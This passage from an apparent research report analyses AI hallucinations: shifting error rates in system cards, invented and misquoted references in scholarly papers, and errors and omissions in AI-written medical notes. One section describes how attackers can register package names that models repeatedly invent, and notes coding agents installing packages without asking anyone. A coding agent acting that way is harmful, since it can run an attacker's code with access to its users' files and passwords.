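| GPT-5.5 against GPT-5.4 | 23 | 3 |

(OpenAI words the 23% as claims being more likely to be correct. Taken literally, that is possible only if fewer than 82% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, so it probably means that false claims were 23% rarer.)

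Both measures improve in all three rows, so the scoring rule affects how fast the models appear to improve but not the direction of the trend. Compounding the changes in the last two rows gives a drop of about 48% in false claims between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, but only about 20% in responses with an error. This assumes the two comparisons used similar prompts. Both drew on conversations in which users had flagged errors.

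OpenAI attributes the 3% to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response. It would need to make roughly a quarter more for the two figures to be consistent. That is an improvement only if users wanted the extra claims, and someone who has to correct every answer before using it has gained almost nothing.

Comparing figures across cards is harder because the definitions change. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2, still counted responses with a major error. The 2026 figures include responses with any factual error, so a wrong middle initial now counts the same as a wrong dose. The baseline safety tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) don't cover hallucination. In August 2026, OpenAI gave both claim-level and response-level rates on three sets of difficult prompts. GPT-5.6 Luna's error rates were over 60% lower than its predecessor's on the set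 of medical, legal and financial prompts, but only about 30% lower on the other two.

The hallucination section of the GPT-6 Astra card reports how often a response contains any error and how often the model repeats an error that a user had flagged. The second measure is useful because it tracks one known mistake regardless of the answer's length. But the section doesn't report what share of claims are false, so a reader can't tell directly whether Astra's claims are more accurate or it just makes fewer of them. Astra's HealthBench answers were almost as long as those of GPT-5.6 Sol (1,760 characters against 1,764), which suggests that shorter answers aren't the main reason for any improvement.

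Anthropic tests factual hallucinations separately from "input hallucinations", according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

Even the same model's rate can change from one system card to the next. Aigazine, a news site, reports from the GPT-5.2 card that GPT-5 Thinking got 1.1% of claims wrong and made a major error in 7.3% of responses. Four months earlier, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%, so the first rate fell while the second rose. At the earlier average of 7.5 claims per response, a 1.1% rate would mean about 0.08 false claims per response, and nearly every one would have to be a major error in a separate response to reach 7.3%. More likely, the answers in the December test were longer or were split into more claims. GPT-5.2 was still best on both measures, with GPT-5 second and GPT-5.1 last.

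HealthBench scores have shifted too. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 62.6, which was 0.7 points below GPT-5.2. In April, after OpenAI updated the test, GPT-5.4's unadjusted score was 55.7, five points below GPT-5.2.

### What one published rate can show

GPT-5 Thinking's 4.8% counts only responses with a major error. The share with any error must be higher unless every response with a minor error also had a major one. With 7.5 claims per response and 4.5% of claims false, there are 0.34 false claims per response, so between 4.8% and 34% of responses could contain an error. If errors were independent, about 29% would.

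A single rate therefore measures one kind of error on one set of prompts, and it can be a poor guide to anyone's own risk. OpenAI warns that error rates should be much higher on user-flagged conversations than in ordinary use. Scores also depend on the model's settings. Fortune (2026) noted that the scores in OpenAI's announcement of Astra were the model's best at any level of reasoning effort. It also quoted two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who said that the system card doesn't always explain its tests properly.

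Comparing two models on the same test is safer, provided the gap is large. The claim-level error rate for o3 was 2.8 times that of GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking would have had to make nearly three times as many claims per response as o3 to lose its lead, and it made fewer. A gap of 10% or 20% is much weaker evidence unless the developer also publishes how many claims each model made and how many questions it declined. Rates that two developers measured with their own prompts and graders can't show which model is more reliable, because even one developer's tests gave the same model 4.5% in August and 1.1% in December.

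## Which errors do the most harm in use

The harm an error does depends on whether readers notice it, how far it spreads, and what people do because of it. The expected-harm sum multiplies similar quantities, but researchers have mostly measured them separately and on different kinds of error.

### Whether readers notice a half-truth

Half-right answers could be more dangerous than completely wrong ones if the true parts make the false part easier to believe. *The Half-Truth Effect and Its Implications for Sustainability* (2022) tested a version of this idea in two survey experiments on messages about sustainable living and genetically modified food. Each message joined two claims as if one followed from the other. An invented example is "Using less energy cuts a household's carbon footprint, so only rich people can live sustainably." People believed a false claim more when a true one came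 before it, even if the two had no logical connection. When the false claim came first, they believed the whole message less.

The paper suggests that an opening truth makes the writer seem trustworthy and readers more inclined to agree, while an opening falsehood does the opposite. If so, a true part makes a false one more believable only when the true part comes first. AI answers may often have that order, since Min and colleagues found that chatbot biographies became less accurate towards the end. But the paper tested messages that its researchers wrote themselves, and AI errors usually fit the surrounding text better than the second half of the example above.

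*Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer TruthfulQA questions in three ways: correctly, with a minor hallucination and with a major one. The 419 participants rated the correct answers as the most accurate, followed by those with minor and then major hallucinations. A warning lowered their ratings of both kinds of hallucination without significantly affecting their ratings of correct answers. Slightly wrong answers were therefore more believable than badly wrong ones, though readers had some sense of the difference even without a warning. Participants rated how accurate the answers seemed and didn't have to find the errors, so the study doesn't show what share a careful reader would catch.

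Citations can also make a statement more believable. In the first experiment in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), people rated an AI system's statements about data as more accurate when they came with citations. All the statements were correct, so the experiment doesn't show whether citations have the same effect on false ones.

*AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) reports that students caught invented references and false facts, and concludes that they missed subtler errors such as flawed reasoning. That conclusion is plausible, but the students' reports can't confirm it because they include only errors the students noticed.

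### Easy errors that reviewers missed

Ansari's paper on the NeurIPS references rates how hard each type of false reference is to detect. It rates leftover template text as trivial to spot, a wholly invented reference as easy, and a plausible invented title as medium. A reference that mixes real and false details, like Paolone, gets a rating of hard, and a working link to the wrong paper gets very hard. These ratings are one author's judgement, with one example of each type, and Ansari didn't test them on reviewers.

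They also depend on how a reader checks. A reader who recognises the nine names in the Paolone reference and stops there will have trouble catching it, but one who searches for its title will quickly have doubts. The same search would reveal that a working link leads to the wrong paper, but not that a real paper is cited for a claim it doesn't contain.

Every paper in the sample, including those with leftover template text, had passed review by three to five people. The reviewers can't have been checking references closely, so how hard an error was to spot made little difference to whether they caught it.

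*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States, many of whom reported checking AI output, for example against other online sources. But published papers suggest that authors often don't check AI-generated references.

### How invented references spread

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives. They estimate that papers in these archives cited 146,932 non-existent works in 2025 alone. Their method had four steps:

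1. Extract the title from each reference and search for it in two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1% of references.
2. Use GPT-4o-mini to set aside references that probably weren't to academic works, which left 2.33% unmatched.
3. Correct badly extracted titles and search again, which left 1.54%.
4. Look up the remaining titles on Google Scholar.

Some real references fail all four steps because of odd formatting or because the databases don't cover them, so Zhao and colleagues don't label any single reference as invented. They count only the excess over the baseline share of unmatched references, which was fairly stable until ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

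| Archive | Papers checked | References (millions) | Non-existent, August 2025 (%) | Non-existent, number that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | 1,465,145 | 44.1 | 0.39 | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 261,928 | 21.2 | 0.21 | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) | 421,698 | 26.8 | 1.91 | 767 |
| PubMed Central (biomedical journals) | 374,807 | 19.2 | 0.27 | 8,140 |

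The total for 2025 assumes that the trends up to August continued to the end of the year. PubMed Central supplies almost two thirds of the August count, and Zhao and colleagues checked only a 10% sample of its papers. The sample has too few references to contain 8,140 invented ones in a month, so that number must be an estimate for the whole archive, scaled up from the sample.

The estimate is probably too low for other reasons. The method checks only titles, so it would accept the MuSR reference despite its wrong authors. It also accepts a title if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited it, even without a record of the work itself, so it may miss the invented references that have been copied most often. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works that appear in Google Scholar only because other papers cite them.

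Most of the growth came from papers with a few unmatched references among many real ones. On SSRN, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 7.4 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 2.0 points. In PubMed Central, the increases were 1.4 and 0.02 points. A reader who spot-checks a few references in such a paper will probably find nothing wrong.

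Language models are the likely cause of the non-existent references. arXiv subfields with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more of these references (a correlation of 0.44). Researchers who cited them tended to be less experienced. On arXiv, they had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than researchers who wrote similar papers, and on SSRN 73% fewer. Small teams and people writing alone also cited non-existent references at higher rates.

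Invented references also give false credit, mostly to researchers who are already prominent. In arXiv papers, Zhao and colleagues found that the names in invented references were 22% less likely than usual to match any known author. Those that did match belonged to researchers with 69% more publications and 58% more citations than the people credited in comparable real references. The matches also favoured men by 6.4 percentage points, though Zhao and colleagues call that evidence only suggestive. The real references in the same papers favoured prominent authors too, so the same bias may affect the much larger number of real papers that models recommend.

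### What moderators and journals catch

Volunteer moderators screen submissions to arXiv, but they don't systematically check references. Zhao and colleagues compared accepted papers with 30,981 rejected manuscripts and estimated that 78.8% of non-existent references got through. They also traced the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references, and 85.3% of the invented references were still in them.

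The 85.3% makes journals look worse than they are, because it covers only the papers they published. A journal that rejects a manuscript removes all its false references at once, at least until the authors submit it elsewhere. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), a news feature in *Nature*, reports that the head of the reference-checking company Grounded AI says its tool flags about ten times as many problems in submissions as in published work. An editor at the *Review of International Political Economy* rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. Journals may therefore be stopping many bad manuscripts while rarely correcting the references in those they accept.

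*Nature*'s reporters also made their own estimate, using a Grounded AI tool to scan more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers and rank them by risk. The reporters checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. In 65, they found at least one reference that apparently doesn't exist. In 22, every flagged reference pointed to a real publication, and they couldn't settle the other 13. If 65 in 4,000 is typical, more than 110,000 of the year's roughly 7 million scholarly publications are affected. The number could be higher, because the tool also flagged several hundred publications that nobody checked.

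Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes a letter to *The Lancet* in which Maxim Topaz and colleagues reported a non-existent reference in one of every 458 PubMed papers from 2025. That rate is much lower than the one in about 62 that *Nature*'s figures imply. The two analyses used different papers and different checks, so the size of the problem is uncertain. The trend is clearer, as Topaz's rate rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

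### Whether a false reference discredits a paper

The NeurIPS board questioned how much GPTZero's findings matter. *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, *Fortune*, 2026) quotes its statement that even if 1.1% of papers contain incorrect references because of AI, "the content of the papers themselves are not necessarily invalidated". Authors might, for example, have given a model a partial description of a paper and asked it to format the reference. That would explain MuSR well but would be a weaker explanation for the 66 references that Ansari matched to nothing real.

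GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, told Goldman that AI results are notoriously hard to reproduce, so readers need citations to trace a result back to something they can test. GPTZero sells citation checks, but Ansari, who doesn't work there, makes a similar case. A false reference points to support that doesn't exist, wastes the time of anyone who looks for it, and credits authors with work they didn't do. The title of a 2026 post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *machine learning research is not serious research*, mocked the board's position.

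ACL 2026, a leading conference on language processing, took a much harder line. Its programme chairs found non-existent references in more than 100 papers they had already accepted, and rejected all of those papers. They argued that a fabricated citation compromises the integrity of the whole document. The conference's parent body later decided that the papers must go through the normal resubmission process.

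The board is right that a false reference doesn't make a proof or an experiment wrong. In one case from *Nature*'s feature, a dental paper cited a garbled version of a real preprint. The journal corrected the reference, and a co-author said the error hadn't affected the conclusions. But references can also be a paper's evidence, as in a literature review. David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini, who study research ethics, propose treating non-existent citations as misconduct when they serve as data in this way. This is a better test than a blanket rule because it depends on how much the paper relies on the reference.

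False references can be a sign of other faults in a paper. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in manuscripts that arXiv rejected did not exist, compared with 0.39% in those it accepted. Since moderators weren't systematically checking references, they had probably found other faults in many of the rejected manuscripts.

### How often people misquote real papers

People misreported their sources long before chatbots. Researchers call this a quotation error, even when the author paraphrases. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined earlier studies and estimated that about 25% of quotations contained an error and about 12% contained a major one. Their 2025 update lowered the estimates to about 17% and 8%, but its Peer Review Congress abstract reports no evidence of improvement in recent years.

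At these rates, serious misquotations would outnumber invented references by about 30 to one. A biomedical paper with 100 references would contain about eight serious misquotations at the 8% rate, while the PubMed Central rate of 0.27% implies about one invented reference in every four such papers. The comparison is rough because the two rates come from different papers and mostly different years, but only a very large error would reverse it.

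In Jeong's tests of AI agents, citations that didn't support the claim far outnumbered citations to papers that didn't exist. Invented references are easier to count, but Zhao and colleagues also describe real papers cited for claims they don't make as the more common problem and the harder one to detect.

### False statements and omissions in medicine

Medical studies have gone furthest in grading errors by the harm they could do. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors check 450 notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of primary care consultations. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They marked a sentence in the note as a hallucination if the transcript didn't support it, and a sentence in the transcript as an omission if it was clinically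 relevant but missing from the note. They called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 191 | 1,712 |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Share that were major (%) | 44 | 16.7 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

A hallucination was 2.6 times as likely as an omission to be major, and Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm. But omissions were nine times as common, so the notes contained 3.4 times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. If doctors miss both equally often, omissions do more harm in total unless the average major hallucination is more than 3.4 times as harmful as the average major omission. The study therefore supports giving each false statement more weight than each omission, as GAMUT does, but not leaving omissions out of a score.

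The balance between hallucinations and omissions also depends on the instructions. Asgari and colleagues tried 18 set-ups on 25 consultations each. One set-up, which had GPT-4 list the facts before writing the note, produced 25 major hallucinations, a large part of the total. Of the two best set-ups, one made 10 major omissions and 1 major hallucination, and the other made no major omissions and 2 major hallucinations.

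*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested the medical advice of 20 language models and four clinical search tools on 100 cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. The study listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take in these cases, and three doctors rated each action from 1 to 9. Omitting an action rated 7 or more counted as an error, as did recommending one rated 3 or less. An error counted as severe only if all three doctors agreed that it was. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across the systems. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

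Part of that share comes from how the benchmark works. Its automatic grader often counts an action as omitted when the answer only implies it, and many of the omissions concern counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might add without being told. Still, the grader agrees with doctors about as well as they agree with each other (a kappa of 0.80 against 0.78). But a benchmark that requires a complete plan will find more omissions than one that requires a short answer.

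NOHARM also found that recommending nothing would risk severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the models did. Scoring rules that penalise only wrong answers give no penalty for recommending nothing, which is reasonable for a trivia question but not when a patient needs an urgent test.

Wu and colleagues had 101 physicians write treatment plans with and without AI help. The help improved the plans, but the physicians often left out good recommendations from the model. A more complete answer therefore helps only if the reader uses the added information.

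In a study of AI-written discharge summaries in real use, physicians gave safety feedback on 100 summaries, according to TechTarget, a technology news publisher. They reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%, but rated about 88% as having no potential for harm. They thought one summary was likely to cause moderate harm, but two independent investigators then decided that it posed no risk.

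Human notes are incomplete too. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* compared AI-written notes with physicians' notes on a scale from 1 to 5. The AI notes scored 4.00 for completeness and 4.52 for correctness, while the physicians' notes scored 4.16 and 4.90. Both scored lower on completeness, but replacing a physician's note with an AI one would reduce correctness more (by 0.38 points, compared with 0.16 for completeness).

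All these results are expert ratings of the harm that errors could cause, and none of the studies counted injured patients. Even such ratings are rare. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of AI-written medical summaries, and only one of those studies analysed the risk to patients.

### How an invented package becomes a security risk

When a model invents a software package, it normally does little damage, because the installation fails and the programmer sees an error message. But if an attacker has registered the invented name, the installation succeeds, and the programmer's computer may run the attacker's code with access to files and passwords. The model makes the same mistake in both cases, but in the second the programmer gets no error message.

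The attack depends on models inventing the same package names repeatedly, because a name that one model invents only once is useless to an attacker. Churilov found that different models can invent the same names. Coding agents add to the risk when they install packages without asking anyone.

In 2024, Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, reported the results of registering a harmless, empty package called `huggingface-cli`, a name that models had kept inventing. It was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months, and a public Alibaba project included it in its installation instructions. This shows that an invented name can reach many people, including some who never asked a model for it, but not how often attackers have exploited such names or what damage has resulted.

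### How far the errors can be ranked

The next table separates documented consequences from expert ratings. Its middle column is partly inference because few studies measured how often readers miss each error.

| Error | Likely to go unnoticed? | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong detail in a reference that still leads to the paper | Yes, unless someone checks every field | Mostly wasted time and misplaced credit |
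| Invented reference | Not if someone searches for the title | Documented: rejected papers, refunds and court sanctions |
| Real source that doesn't support the claim | Yes, unless someone reads the source | Rated: about half of human quotation errors are major |
| Invented package | Only after someone registers the name | Documented: downloads of a harmless test package |
| False statement in a medical note | Depends on whether the reader knows the patient | Rated: 44% major |
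| Omission from a medical note | Often, because there is nothing on the page to check | Rated: 16.7% major, but more major errors in total |

The harm from invented references is the best documented, partly because they are easy to prove. Ansari notes that Deloitte Australia refunded A$98,000 after fabricated citations turned up in a report for the government. This kind of harm falls on the people who relied on the AI and got caught. But if a doctor follows a real study that a model has misreported, the harm falls on the patient and may never be traced to the model.

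The evidence supports some comparisons within a field. In research papers, misreported sources probably do more total harm than invented ones, because they are far more common and harder to spot. Invented sources would do more only if each one did much more damage than a misreported one, and nothing in these studies suggests that. A wrong page number or year does less harm than either, provided the reader can still find the paper. In medical notes, a false statement is worse than an omission, but omissions probably do more harm in total.

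Comparisons between fields have much less support. Asgari and colleagues call an error major if it could change a patient's treatment, while Jergas and Baethge call an error major if it seriously misreports a source, whatever the consequences. Their figures for major errors, 44% and 8%, therefore can't be compared on one scale of harm.
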